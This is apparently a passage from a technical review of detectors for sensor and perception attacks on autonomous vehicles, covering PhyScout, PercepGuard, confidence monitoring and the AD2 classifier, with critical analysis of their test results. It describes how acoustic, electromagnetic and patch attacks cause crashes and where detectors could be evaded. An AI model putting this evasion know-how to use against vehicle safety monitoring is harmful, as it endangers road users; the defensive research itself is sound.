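The other attacks were just as crude. To falsify the position, the researchers changed one coordinate from about 60 to 1. The detector's measure of position change rose from 4 to 60, above the threshold of 20, while the mean error stayed normal. To hide a car, they moved its reported location so far away that its box disappeared, and the simulated vehicle drove into the car. They also relabeled the car ahead as a "bird". Apollo doesn't treat a flying bird as an obstacle, so it drove on and crashed.

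The 2025 detector caught 99.5% of attacks outside fog. Xu and colleagues compared it with two detectors that each look for one kind of attack. DetectorGuard looks only for hidden objects and caught 74% of them. PercepGuard, from *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023), looks only for changed labels and caught 99% of them. Half a percentage point means little in a test of this size, so the new detector's advantages over PercepGuard are its speed and the wider range of attacks it covers.

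It isn't clear what the 99.5% is a share of. Xu and colleagues list two fog-free weather settings. Ten runs of each of the four attacks in each setting make 80 runs, and a single miss would lower the rate to 98.75%. One miss in 200 runs gives exactly 99.5%, so they may have run more settings than they list. Or they may have counted frames instead of attacks, in which case the figure wouldn't show how many attacks went completely unnoticed.

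Detection took 64 to 82 milliseconds, depending on the attack. A car at 120 km/h travels about 2.7 metres in 82 milliseconds, so this is fast enough to be useful. In the PhyScout tests, a false reading took 208 milliseconds to pass through Apollo's prediction, planning and control software, while the detector could warn the control software within 85 milliseconds. PhyScout used only about 8% of the processor while the car was moving, though the processor was a desktop model in a laboratory server.

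These short delays are for attacks large enough to stand out almost at once. Neither detector adds up small errors as CUSUM does, so the figures don't show how long either would take to detect a weak attack, or whether it would detect one at all.

The results are least detailed on false alarms. The 2025 paper has a passage headed as an analysis of false positives, but it gives no false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues report only that false alarms occurred at motorway speed and came from the false-motion check, the check that matters most for an attack on a gyroscope. Without a rate, readers can't work out how many false alarms a driver would face per hour.

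In fog, this detector and both of its rivals had a success rate of 0%, partly because the object detector's boxes flickered on and off. Xu and colleagues excluded heavy fog from PhyScout's scope in 2024, arguing that commercial driving systems can't handle it either. That is a fair point about driving, but a car that slows down in fog and keeps going would do so without its attack detector.

### What an altered message leaves out

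A program simulated these attacks by intercepting messages inside Apollo, changing the numbers and passing them on, without disturbing any sensor. In the PhyScout paper, Xu and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that altered messages are steadier than physical attacks, so they consider them stealthier and harder to detect. They could also start an attack at any time and place. But they concede that physical attacks may affect the corners and map points differently, and that their measures need more validation outside the simulator.

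Their defence is reasonable for an attack on satellite navigation, which produces a wrong position in any case and leaves the camera images unaffected. It is much weaker for sound aimed at a gyroscope.

In the 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues describe false-motion attacks as falsifying the rotation rate measured by the IMU, and they cite acoustic attacks as examples. In their test, however, they changed the car's sideways position and kept its orientation the same. PhyScout, the 2024 paper, appears to use the same run, with the same frames and the same peak of 132, but to represent a gradual false drift in position, which it associates with satellite spoofing. PhyScout lists IMU spoofing as a separate attack but describes no simulation of it.

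The false drift was also very fast. CARLA measures position in metres, so even at ten frames per second, a shift of 0.2 per frame makes the car appear to slide sideways at 2 metres per second, which is faster than in an ordinary lane change. Both papers list only one strength for each attack, so they can't show where detection starts to fail. If the error grew in proportion to the shift, it would drop to the threshold of 40 at a shift of about 0.06 per frame. The real limit could be higher or lower, because the error depends on when the software starts pairing the wrong corners.

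The way the team chose the thresholds makes this problem worse. For PhyScout, they ran each attack in five scenarios, repeated the normal and attacked versions five times each, and set the threshold between the highest normal error and the lowest attacked error. This is a sensible way to get a first value, but a threshold chosen to separate these attacks from normal driving will catch more attacks of the same kind and strength. A high success rate on them is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch gentler attacks.

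The hiding test leaves out even more, because the researchers deleted a car from Apollo's list of obstacles without blurring the camera image. The detector could therefore still find the car's corners where it expected them. In a Poltergeist attack, the blur would also damage the corners that the hiding rule relies on. The rule might still work under slight blur, but neither paper tests this.

### The robot trials

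Both teams also used a real vehicle, a small ground robot with a camera and an IMU. They attacked it with printed adversarial patches, patterns designed to make an object detector miss or mislabel something. In the 2025 trials, one patch made the robot's software report a stop sign as a sports ball. Neither team disturbed the robot's IMU, so the robot trials tested only the rules for hidden objects and changed labels.

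The PhyScout trials took place indoors on a scaled-down road. The robot started 5 metres from a stop sign and drove towards it at 1 metre per second, with the sign facing it or turned by 30 or 45 degrees. The detector raised an alarm for every adversarial sign and for none of the ordinary ones.

The 0% false alarm rate comes from very little driving. Xu and colleagues mention twenty trials in one place and ten in another. If they made ten attack-free runs at each of the three angles, they drove 30 runs of about five seconds each, or two and a half minutes in total, at walking pace. Seeing no false alarms in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10% per run. The trials also did not include high speeds, which caused false alarms in the 2025 simulations. The PhyScout team state in their introduction that they measured the effect of vehicle speed and image resolution and found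 the detector robust, but their evaluation contains no results for either.

They did try to disrupt the detector deliberately. In a recorded street scene with the car waiting at a traffic light, they moved corners by 15 pixels each and counted how many they had to move before the error changed noticeably. The answer was more than 62%. They also generated adversarial patches of three sizes and pasted them into a frame, with almost no effect. The mean error stayed between 3.4 and 4.7. (For the largest patch, the printed mean is higher than the printed maximum, so at least one of those figures is wrong.)

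Both experiments tested whether the error could be pushed up, which would cause false alarms, but someone hiding a false motion wants the error to stay low. The results therefore show that a small sticker is unlikely to set off the alarm, not that the detector is hard to evade. If anything, they suggest that an attacker could add some false motion without setting off the alarm. If a patched frame gives an error of about 4 and the patches made little difference, then the normal error in that scene was probably also about 4, a tenth of the threshold for false motion.

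### Why combining sensors does not detect an attack

Many vehicles and devices already combine camera and IMU data to estimate their motion, but this doesn't necessarily protect them from signal injection. The best evidence for this comes from headsets. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) played sound at a HoloLens 2, a Microsoft headset that places virtual objects in the wearer's view and uses cameras and an IMU to track its position.

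They first worked in software, with a recording of someone walking about 4 metres. They left the camera images unchanged, added a constant error to the IMU data, and ran both through the tracking program ORB-SLAM3. PhyScout borrows its mapping method from another program in the same family. An error of 2.1 metres per second squared on one accelerometer axis put the final position about 1.1 metres off, and an error of 4.1 put it about 1.8 metres off. When the error exceeded about 6.1 metres per second squared for the accelerometer, or about 1.6 radians per second for the gyroscope, the program lost track and restarted as if the headset were back at its starting point.

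The combined estimate was wrong by more than a metre even though the camera images were correct throughout. The program computes the motion that best fits all the data, so a moderately false IMU reading pulls its estimate in the wrong direction. A large error causes a restart, but the program restarts after any loss of tracking, and Huang and colleagues describe no alarm to warn the wearer of an attack.

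The tracking program OpenVINS, by contrast, doesn't restart after losing track, and an acceleration error of 2 metres per second squared made the error in its estimated position grow without limit. The estimate could look normal during a brief disturbance, then develop a growing error after the disturbance had stopped. A detector that monitored only the final position estimate would have raised its alarm too late.

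The real headset behaved much like ORB-SLAM3. Huang and colleagues mounted it on a remote-controlled toy car and played sound while the car drove forwards. In over 90% of trials, the headset's estimated position jumped back to the start. Quieter sound did not cause this jump, probably because the cameras corrected for the small disturbance. Sound also had no effect while the headset was stationary, so a bench test with a stationary device could make a system look safer than it is. The sound in these trials disturbed the accelerometer, and the team showed the effects of a false gyroscope reading only in software. A second headset, the Meta Quest 3, showed no clear response to sound.

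*False Reality* (2025) gives similar results for simulated attacks on virtual-reality tracking. Its researchers added a fluctuating error to the IMU data in standard test recordings, then ran the recordings through programs that combine camera and IMU data. Two measures of position error rose by 171% and 195%, to 0.40 and 0.32 metres. Slower fluctuations caused larger errors.

Combining the sensors can make an attack harder to detect. Suppose a gyroscope under attack reports that the vehicle is turning at 0.50 radians per second while the camera shows no turn. If the software gives the gyroscope a weight of 20%, the combined estimate is 0.10. A detector with a threshold of 0.20 would raise an alarm if it compared the camera with the gyroscope, but not if it compared the camera with the combined estimate.

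This matters for PhyScout and its successor, because both take the vehicle's position and orientation from the driving software's output. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that this estimate can come from one sensor or several combined, because the detector then works with many vehicles. That may well be an advantage against satellite spoofing. In an attack using sound, however, the combined estimate could stay nearly correct and the detector could raise no alarm while the false gyroscope reading kept driving the image stabiliser.

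### The missing road test

*Banshee* comes closest to a physical test of a visual-inertial detector. Li and colleagues suggest comparing the video with the gyroscope readings as a defence, but they didn't try it, and they warn that a sophisticated attacker might make the two agree. They did attack a commercial drone in flight with real sound and disrupted its tracking in 80% of trials, so the conditions for a physical test of the defence already exist, at least for drones.

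In work on road vehicles, Hong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ESP Spoofing*, studied sound attacks on the gyroscopes used in electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid. They also considered a defence based on a neural network, which is different from a check against camera motion.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test of a visual-inertial detector against real sound on a road vehicle. Repeating Ji and colleagues' city drive while also recording the phone's gyroscope and lens position would supply the attacked cases for a first test, without needing a production car. The attack-free cases would take longer to collect because they would have to include motorways, potholes, tunnels and bad weather.

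## What does a sudden fall in detection confidence reveal?

A sudden fall in detection confidence shows that the object detector has weaker evidence for an object than it had a moment ago, but it doesn't show why. Either blur from an attack or a passing van can cause it. Monitoring confidence is appealing because it needs no extra sensor, but as of December 2026 there appears to be no published test of such a monitor against signal injection, so the case for it is indirect.

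### Where the score comes from

An object detector evaluates thousands of overlapping regions in each image and calculates a box and scores for each. In YOLOv3, a widely used detector, one score measures how likely the region is to contain any object, and others measure how well the contents fit each label. The software multiplies the first score by each of the others, so a region with 0.95 for "contains an object" and 0.95 for "person" gets a detection confidence of 0.90 for "person". Newer versions of YOLO calculate a single score for each label. The software then discards duplicate boxes around the same object and any box that scores below a cut-off.

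Training raises the scores of regions that match boxes drawn by people and lowers the scores of the rest. This does not guarantee that a score of 0.90 means a 90% chance of being right. A detector is *calibrated* if its scores do work as probabilities. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors in unfamiliar conditions, gives the example that predictions scoring 0.8 should be correct about 80% of the time.

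Researchers measure calibration by grouping detections with similar confidence scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its detections that are correct. If a group of 100 detections has an average score of 0.8 and 60 are correct, the gap is 0.2. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime driving images and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes. The error of the three YOLO models stayed below 0.03 in all conditions. The error ranged from 0.20 to 0.28 for Faster R-CNN, the detector in Ji and colleagues' road test, and from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR. A score of 0.90 therefore means different things in different detectors, and a threshold that suits one may not suit another.

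A well-calibrated detector can still miss many objects. When the YOLO11m model reported a pedestrian, it was right about as often at night (74% of the time) as in clear daylight (75%), but it found only 36% of the pedestrians at night, compared with 55% in daylight. The calibration error doesn't include the pedestrians it missed, because a missed object has no score. The error can also look misleadingly small because many detections have scores close to zero, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). Most of those detections are wrong, so their low scores are accurate and bring the average error down.

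Recalibrating a detector's confidence scores doesn't restore the objects it missed. In a test on foggy street scenes described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration made the scores more trustworthy, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

A monitor that looks for sudden falls can work without perfect calibration, because it compares an object's score with the same object's earlier scores. But poor calibration can exaggerate a change. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025), a neural network that judged whether an image contained a vehicle gave scores too close to 0 and 1. Scores like these can fall sharply after only a modest loss of evidence.

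### Following one pedestrian

The monitor first has to link the pedestrian in this frame to the same pedestrian in the last frame. Tracking software uses each box's recent movement to predict its next position, then matches that prediction to the new box that overlaps it most. The result is a track, a list of one object's boxes and scores over time. The monitor can then check each track for problems using three simple rules, whose thresholds here are illustrative.

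- **One-frame drop:** raise an alarm if the score falls by more than 0.30 from one frame to the next.
- **Drop from a running average:** raise an alarm if the score is more than 0.30 below its recent average for three frames in a row.
- **Unexplained disappearance:** raise an alarm if the object is missing for five frames although its path should have kept it in view.

Suppose a pedestrian has scored a steady 0.90, then falls to 0.35 and stays there. The one-frame rule raises an alarm at once, because the drop is 0.55. For the second rule, the monitor updates the average after each frame:

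new average = 0.8 × old average + 0.2 × latest score

| Frame | Score | Average before this frame | Drop from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

The second rule raises its alarm at frame 4, a fifteenth of a second after the one-frame rule if the camera records 30 frames per second. But it ignores a single bad frame, which is useful because detectors often lose an object briefly without any attack, as *PerceMon* notes (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021). By frame 5 the average has fallen so far that the drop no longer counts. The monitor should therefore stop updating the average once it detects a possible attack, or it will soon treat 0.35 as normal.

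A gradual fall is harder to catch. If the score drops by 0.05 per frame and takes 11 frames to reach 0.35, the one-frame rule never triggers. The second rule doesn't either, because the average follows the score down and the gap between them never reaches 0.25. Giving the latest score a weight of 5% instead of 20% slows the average, so the gap passes 0.30 in the seventh frame. But a slower average also makes the monitor more likely to trigger when a pedestrian walks into shade.

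The detector's cut-off can also hide a fall in confidence. If the software discards every detection scored below 0.5, the monitor never receives the pedestrian's 0.35, and the pedestrian seems to vanish completely. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (2026) uses a lower cut-off of 0.001 to avoid losing weak detections. A monitor could do the same and keep only the weak boxes near a tracked object's predicted position, since most of the others will be clutter.

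When no box remains, the third rule has to rely on the object's path. Suppose the pedestrian's box was in the middle of a picture 1,280 pixels wide and moving right by 4 pixels per frame. Five frames later it should have moved 20 pixels and still be far from the edge. If no other object's box covers that spot, the path doesn't explain the disappearance. If the box had been 10 pixels from the edge, the pedestrian would probably have left the picture. Xu and colleagues' rule for hidden objects also checks whether the object's corners are still there.

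Waiting five frames takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a related check for flickering, where an object keeps appearing and disappearing in successive frames. This check could catch an attack that works only intermittently and so never removes an object for five frames in a row.

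### A van, glare and a tunnel

The pedestrian's score could also fall from 0.90 to 0.35 without an attack. To tell the causes apart, the monitor has to check what happened to the other objects in the picture and what the other sensors measured.

| Cause | Which scores fall | Evidence for this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Passing van | Those of objects behind the van | The van's box covers the pedestrian's predicted position, and LiDAR measures a nearer surface there |
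| Glare | Those of objects near the bright patch | Pixels are saturated, and the sun is low and ahead |
| Tunnel entrance | Nearly all, at the same time | The map shows a tunnel, and the whole picture darkens |
| Sound aimed at a stabiliser's gyroscope | Potentially all, with blur | The gyroscope reports a turn that the wheels and steering don't |

These patterns follow from how each cause works. They are not measured error rates, and real cases will be messier.

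The van should be the easiest cause to rule out, if the detector finds it. A large van close to the camera may fill so much of the image that its bounding box is unreliable, and then LiDAR or radar has to detect the van instead. The pedestrian should also reappear on the other side of the van.

Glare is more ambiguous, because an attacker with a laser can saturate pixels too. The time of day and the car's heading show whether the sun could be responsible. If the sun is behind the car, something else caused the bright patch, possibly an attack or just a reflection from a shop window.

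A tunnel entrance looks most like an acoustic attack because it can lower every confidence score at once. The scores should recover as the camera adjusts its exposure, but an attack could also start at the entrance, so a map showing the tunnel isn't enough to rule out an attack. Comparing the gyroscope's readings with those from the wheels and steering works in the dark as well as in daylight.

LiDAR or radar can confirm that the pedestrian is still there, which may be enough for braking, but neither can show why the camera stopped detecting the pedestrian. That confirmation is only a first step in detecting an attack, because LiDAR would also detect a pedestrian hidden from the camera by glare or darkness.

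One test suggests that comparing sensors can be more sensitive than watching the object detector's output. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), researchers looked for disagreements between LiDAR and camera data. They detected a false LiDAR signal 1.5 metres wide nearly every time, although the object detector's average precision, a standard measure of accuracy, had fallen by only 0.06. For attacks on the camera, their detection rate passed 90% once about 24% of the image was contaminated. By then the camera detector's average precision had dropped to 54%, so much of the harm was already visible.

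### The Los Alamos experiment

The most direct measurement of how sound changes confidence comes from the webcam experiment that Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues ran at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They mounted the webcam directly on a speaker and showed it 100 photographs from COCO, a public image collection. They recorded three seconds of video for each photograph under each sound condition, including silence, and ran the detector YOLO11 on every frame.

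At the most harmful pitches, the detection rate fell by nearly 10% and average confidence by over 7%. The webcam had no stabiliser, so a false gyroscope reading didn't cause these falls. The researchers suspect the autofocus, whose lens is light and free to move. The results therefore give little indication of how far scores would fall with a stabilised camera.

The paper doesn't specify whether the falls are relative or in percentage points, but either way average confidence stays well above a threshold of 0.30. From an average of 0.80, a relative fall of 7% gives 0.74 and a fall of 7 points gives 0.73.

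Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem, because scores also vary from frame to frame without an attack. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the attack lowers their average by 0.06. A threshold set 0.06 below the normal average would flag half the attacked frames, but also about 12% of attack-free frames. At 30 frames per second, that is more than three false alarms per second for every object in view.

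Averaging over many frames reduces this random variation, and CUSUM could add up the small falls. This might work well on the bench, where the researchers could compare against a silent recording of the same photograph. A car has no such recording, and over three seconds of driving the pedestrian may get closer, turn or step into shade, any of which could change the score by 0.06.

An average can also hide large falls in confidence for a few objects. If seven out of eight objects stay at 0.80 and the eighth falls to 0.35, the average drops by 7%, and a monitor that tracks each object would easily detect the fall. If all eight fall to 0.74 instead, the average is almost the same, but the monitor detects nothing. The published averages don't show which of these happened, though this matters more for detection than the averages do.

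Vanished objects also make the figures harder to interpret. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of detections that score at least 0.5, so an object with no detection at all isn't counted. If one person scores 0.90 and another 0.40, the average is 0.65. If the detector then misses the second person, the average rises to 0.90, although the detector has got worse. A monitor therefore has to track individual objects and count the missing ones.

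The experiment did not test a defence. The closest test of a similar monitor is in *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), which scored changes in YOLOv3's output and required a change to persist for several frames because trackers tolerate brief losses. But it added digital noise and brightness changes to recorded video and did not disturb a sensor. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, 2023) also combined evidence over several frames, using a majority vote to detect tampered traffic signs.

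### Hidden, invented and relabelled objects

Confidence monitoring is best suited to hiding attacks, but even then the score may give little warning. In Ji and colleagues' trials with blur filters, slight blur lowered a car's score by only 0.078, and medium blur then hid the car. An attack that blurs the picture quickly could skip the intermediate scores, leaving only the disappearance rule to catch it. If the attack starts before a pedestrian comes into view, there is no track or earlier score to compare against. As *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains, object detectors don't estimate the probability that a region is empty, so the absence of a box doesn't show that the road is clear.

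A rule about falling scores would not react to an invented object, because the object has no earlier score to fall from. The false "person" in Ji and colleagues' trials, for example, scored 0.902. A rule from Balakrishnan and colleagues might catch it, because it requires any object that scores above 0.8 away from the edges of the picture to have scored above 0.7 in the previous frame. A false person who suddenly appears at 0.902 breaks this rule, but so does a real child stepping out from behind a parked car. It would be more dangerous for a planner to dismiss that child as an attack than for the attack to succeed.

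The same rule would miss the fall from 0.90 to 0.35, because it checks only objects that score highly in the current frame. It would react later, when the pedestrian's score jumped back up. To catch the fall, a designer would have to reverse the rule and check whether every object that scored highly in the previous frame still does. Balakrishnan and colleagues ran their rules in the CARLA simulator and measured only the computing time, which was about half a millisecond per frame with ten objects, not how many attacks the rules would catch.

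When an attack changes an object's label, what the monitor records depends on whether it tracks the bounding box or the label. In Ji and colleagues' work, blur caused the detector to label a car as a "bus". A monitor tracking the box would have recorded a slight rise in confidence. A monitor tracking the label "car" would have recorded a disappearance, but it would also do so whenever the detector switched between "car" and "truck" for a distant vehicle.

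Some attacks on tracking may not noticeably change the confidence. When Li and colleagues made a simulated drone's tracker switch to the wrong target, the tracker's confidence stayed about the same.

### Does the object move like its label?

A label change that leaves the score high may still conflict with the object's movement. PercepGuard, the detector in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, checks for this conflict. It feeds the position, height and width of an object's box in each frame to a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the track with each new box. The network predicts the object's label from the boxes alone. If the prediction differs from the object detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

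If a car driving at 40 mph follows a "person" whose bounding box stays in the middle of the camera image, the person must also be moving at about 40 mph. The label is almost certainly wrong, however confident the object detector is.

PercepGuard needs about five frames. Its developers give this as 0.17 seconds, assuming 30 frames per second, but their test videos had five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement. Bounding boxes move much less in 0.17 seconds, so at 30 frames per second the network might need more frames to tell walking from driving.

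The false-positive rate was 5% of tracked objects on real driving video and 8% in CARLA. At 5%, a car that tracked 40 objects on one street would raise about two false alarms. The developers suggest sending the alarm to the planning software as a warning instead of having the software ignore the object.

Simulated attacks used digital patches to change a car's label to "person". PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of these attacks when the attacker didn't try to evade it. When the attacker also tried to make the bounding boxes move like a person's, PercepGuard caught 98.7% of attacks with the smallest patch and 85.7% with the largest, which could cover the back of most cars.

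Adding the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object appeared to solve this. The true-positive rate against the adaptive attacker was 99.4% when the attacker controlled only the camera, 85.3% when they also falsified the speed sensor, and 72.7% when they falsified LiDAR as well. Some of the improvement may come from the change of dataset, because the 85.7% comes from real video and the 99.4% from CARLA, and the developers give no result for the same attack in CARLA without the speed data.

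In another simulation, the attacker could alter much more of the picture than a patch covers, which is closer to what sound does to a camera. PercepGuard caught only 42% of these adaptive attacks on real video without speed data, but 97% in CARLA with speed data. An attacker using sound would affect the whole picture but have far less control over the position and shape of each bounding box.

The developers also tested attacks on real vehicles. They showed images on the back of a truck, using a monitor or a projector, while a car with a dashcam followed. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses involved pictures of people shown while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible walking speed. Physical conditions made the bounding boxes unsteady, which made the attacks easier to catch.

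Other researchers had less success with PercepGuard. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences built for the test, in which a car's label changed to "pedestrian". This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and 1 is perfect. PercepGuard also rarely reacted to the subtly shifted bounding boxes in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) or to one type of attack on drone tracking in *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025).

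PercepGuard can't check a hidden object because there are no boxes to analyse. Its developers suggest that it could catch some invented objects, such as a stop sign that moves with the traffic. None of their tests used signal injection. The most successful relabelling in Ji and colleagues' road test, from car to bus, would be hard for PercepGuard to detect because cars and buses move similarly.

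## Can a classifier recognise an attacked image?

In simulator tests, classifiers have recognised the kinds of attack in their training data with few or no errors. Few tests have checked whether they would recognise a real attack on the road, or whether they would ignore an ordinary wet lens.

An image classifier labels the image directly, for example as "clean" or "attacked". Unlike a confidence monitor, it doesn't depend on an object detector's output, which matters for end-to-end driving agents. These neural networks turn sensor data directly into a planned path or a steering command, and may never produce boxes or scores for a monitor to check.

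### Measuring sharpness

The simplest classifier measures how sharp the picture is. Blur turns abrupt changes in brightness into gradual ones, and a calculation called the Laplacian detects this by comparing each pixel with its neighbours.

A row of six pixels that crosses a sharp edge might have brightness values of 50, 50, 50, 200, 200 and 200. Adding each inner pixel's two neighbours and subtracting twice its own value gives 0, 150, −150 and 0. If blur spreads the edge out to 50, 50, 100, 150, 200 and 200, the results are 50, 0, 0 and −50, and their variance, a measure of spread, falls from 11,250 to 1,250. A monitor does the same calculation in two dimensions and raises an alarm when the variance is too low.

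The measure needs no training, but it depends on the scene, because a blank tunnel wall has few edges even in a perfect picture. The measure also probably won't catch an attack that adds coloured stripes, because the stripes have edges too.

### How AD2 compares cameras and frames

The other method is to train a neural network on clean and attacked images and let it find the differences. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) did this in *AD2* for three attacks in the CARLA simulator. Two of them simulated signal injection, one by adding blur like Poltergeist's and the other by adding the coloured stripes that electromagnetic injection causes. The third was a digital attack called Steal Now, Attack Later, which changes pixels slightly so that object detectors report ghost objects. It isn't signal injection, because the attacker has to alter the image data directly.

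AD2 takes in six images, from the left, centre and right cameras at the current moment and a twentieth of a second earlier. A small network reduces each image to 64 numbers. An attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each item when combining it with the others, then compares the images across the three cameras, and a second attention layer compares them across the two moments. The last part of the network labels the input as clean, acoustic blur, digital attack or electromagnetic distortion.

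Cameras with overlapping views should agree about what they both see, and images taken a twentieth of a second apart should also agree, because a street changes little in that time. An attack may break either kind of agreement.

AD2 must also have learned what each distortion looks like, because disagreement alone wouldn't show whether a frame was attacked. The label always refers to the current frame, and the data include both clean and attacked frames that follow attacked ones. A sudden change could therefore mean that an attack has started or that it has just stopped. Sahu and colleagues report no test with the extra cameras or the earlier frame removed, so it isn't clear how much either one helps.

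### What the attacks did to simulated driving

Before testing the detector, Sahu and colleagues measured how much harm the attacks did. They ran two publicly released end-to-end agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, on one busy 1,130-metre route. An agent's driving score is the percentage of the route it completes, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.6 for hitting another vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. An agent that finishes the route but hits two vehicles scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36.

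| Frames with simulated acoustic blur | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 70 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

With blur on every frame, Transfuser had 11 collisions, ran three red lights and got stuck after 65% of the route. Interfuser completed 9% of the route and spent almost half its driving outside its lane. The attack did not affect the other sensors, so Transfuser, which combines camera and LiDAR data, failed despite having correct LiDAR data.

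The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. Sahu and colleagues report one score for each setting and note that a slight change in one control action can change everything that follows, including how the surrounding traffic behaves. Interfuser scored only 74 without an attack because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, yet it scored 100 in three of its nine runs with electromagnetic distortion. Transfuser moved about 3 metres when the heaviest distortion affected every frame, but scored 100 when the same distortion affected every fourth frame.

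The route was also an easy one for Transfuser. It comes from the Longest6 benchmark, which has 36 routes, six kinds of weather and six times of day. *MeanFuser* (2026) gives Transfuser's average over the benchmark as 47.3 without any attack. Both agents' scores collapsed under continuous blur, which is hard to put down to chance. Interfuser's fall from 74 to 70 could easily be chance, since it finished the route and lost points for a single red light.

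Sahu and colleagues did not connect AD2 to either agent. They suggest that an alarm could trigger a safe stop but leave that for future work, so nobody has measured how many of these collisions the detector would have prevented.

### How the detectors compared

To test the detectors, Sahu and colleagues recorded pictures on two other drives through the simulator, each along a different route. One drive supplied 11,210 training samples and the other 4,450 test samples. The table gives the share of test samples that each method labelled correctly.

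| Method | Clean | Acoustic blur | Digital attack | Electromagnetic distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness | 89.8% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Anomaly detection (CoP) | 0.7% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CyberDet | 97.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The sharpness measure detected blur well but was almost useless against the other two attacks. The published rates imply that it raised some kind of alarm on roughly 11% of the samples with those attacks, barely more than the 10% for clean samples.

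Anomaly detection learns only what normal pictures look like, so the defender doesn't need examples of the attack. One version, CoP, reduces each picture to a list of numbers and finds the main ways those lists vary among normal pictures. It then rebuilds each new picture's list using only those variations, and counts the picture as unusual if the rebuilt list is far from the original.

The method failed badly here. It labelled nearly every sample without blur as electromagnetic distortion, including over 99% of the clean ones, so its 100% in the last column is meaningless. A second version recognised no clean samples. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), the source of the method, tested it on telling one collection of photographs from others, which is a different task from spotting a slightly altered picture of a familiar street. When Sahu and colleagues plotted the numbers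 for their pictures, the blurred ones were partly separate from the rest, while the other attacked pictures were mixed in with the clean ones.

CyberDet, which Sasu and Grigorescu published in 2025, calculates differences within an image and passes them to a large neural network. It labelled 98.1% of samples correctly. AD2 has about a twentieth as many parameters and made no errors. It took 0.16 milliseconds per sample on a workstation graphics card, compared with CyberDet's 0.26.

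The test was smaller than its 4,450 samples suggest. Each sample is a pair of moments, and either moment can be clean or attacked. With three attacks, every pair can appear in ten versions, four ending in a clean frame and two in each kind of attacked frame. The published counts of 1,780 clean samples and 890 for each attack match this pattern for 445 pairs. Sahu and colleagues took the pairs one second apart, so the test probably covers about seven and a half minutes of driving. Seeing no false alarms in so short a drive is weak evidence of how many there would be in an hour.

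### From simulated to real attacks

AD2's training and test routes were different, but the attacks were the same. A program added the blur to finished pictures, without modelling a gyroscope, a lens or a stabiliser. The network may have learned to recognise real blur or some regularity that the program leaves behind, and testing it on another street with the same program can't show which.

The simulation of electromagnetic distortion has somewhat better support. Sahu and colleagues took it from *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025). It swaps colour values in chosen rows of an image to make stripes. Liao and colleagues tested it on 100 photographs for which they had versions from real attacks at three strengths, matching the number and position of the real stripes. They then measured how much accuracy a dozen object detectors lost on the real and simulated versions.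 The losses did not differ significantly in any comparison.

That is good evidence that the simulated stripes do about as much harm as real ones. A classifier might still tell them apart, because two distortions can harm an object detector equally and look different. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that real attacks also leave noisy dots in the picture. The simulation produces only stripes.

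Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on real attacks, using a small camera in a laboratory. They cut 90 attacked street scenes into slices 100 pixels high and at most 16 pixels wide, and their network made no errors even on slices one pixel wide. A classifier can therefore learn to recognise real electromagnetic distortion. But they don't say whether they kept all the slices of each picture together when they divided the data, so the test may have included slices of pictures used in training. They also warn that lighting, texture and movement can mimic an attack, and that such a classifier would need far more varied data to work elsewhere.

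Attacks that differ from those in the training data are harder still to detect. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers to detect ten designs of adversarial patch. When the training data included the design, the best classifier was about 99% accurate. When they trained on one design and tested on the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.9% on one collection of photographs and 76.9% on another. The type of classifier that did best on familiar patches was among those that lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Kumar and Agarwal say near-perfect results on familiar patches give a "false sense of security".

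In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), however, a classifier trained on one digital attack recognised several others with an average accuracy of 99.8%. But those attacks all use a neural network's gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the network's error, so they may well leave similar traces. Acoustic blur and coloured stripes are produced in different ways, so training on one is unlikely to help a classifier much in recognising the other.

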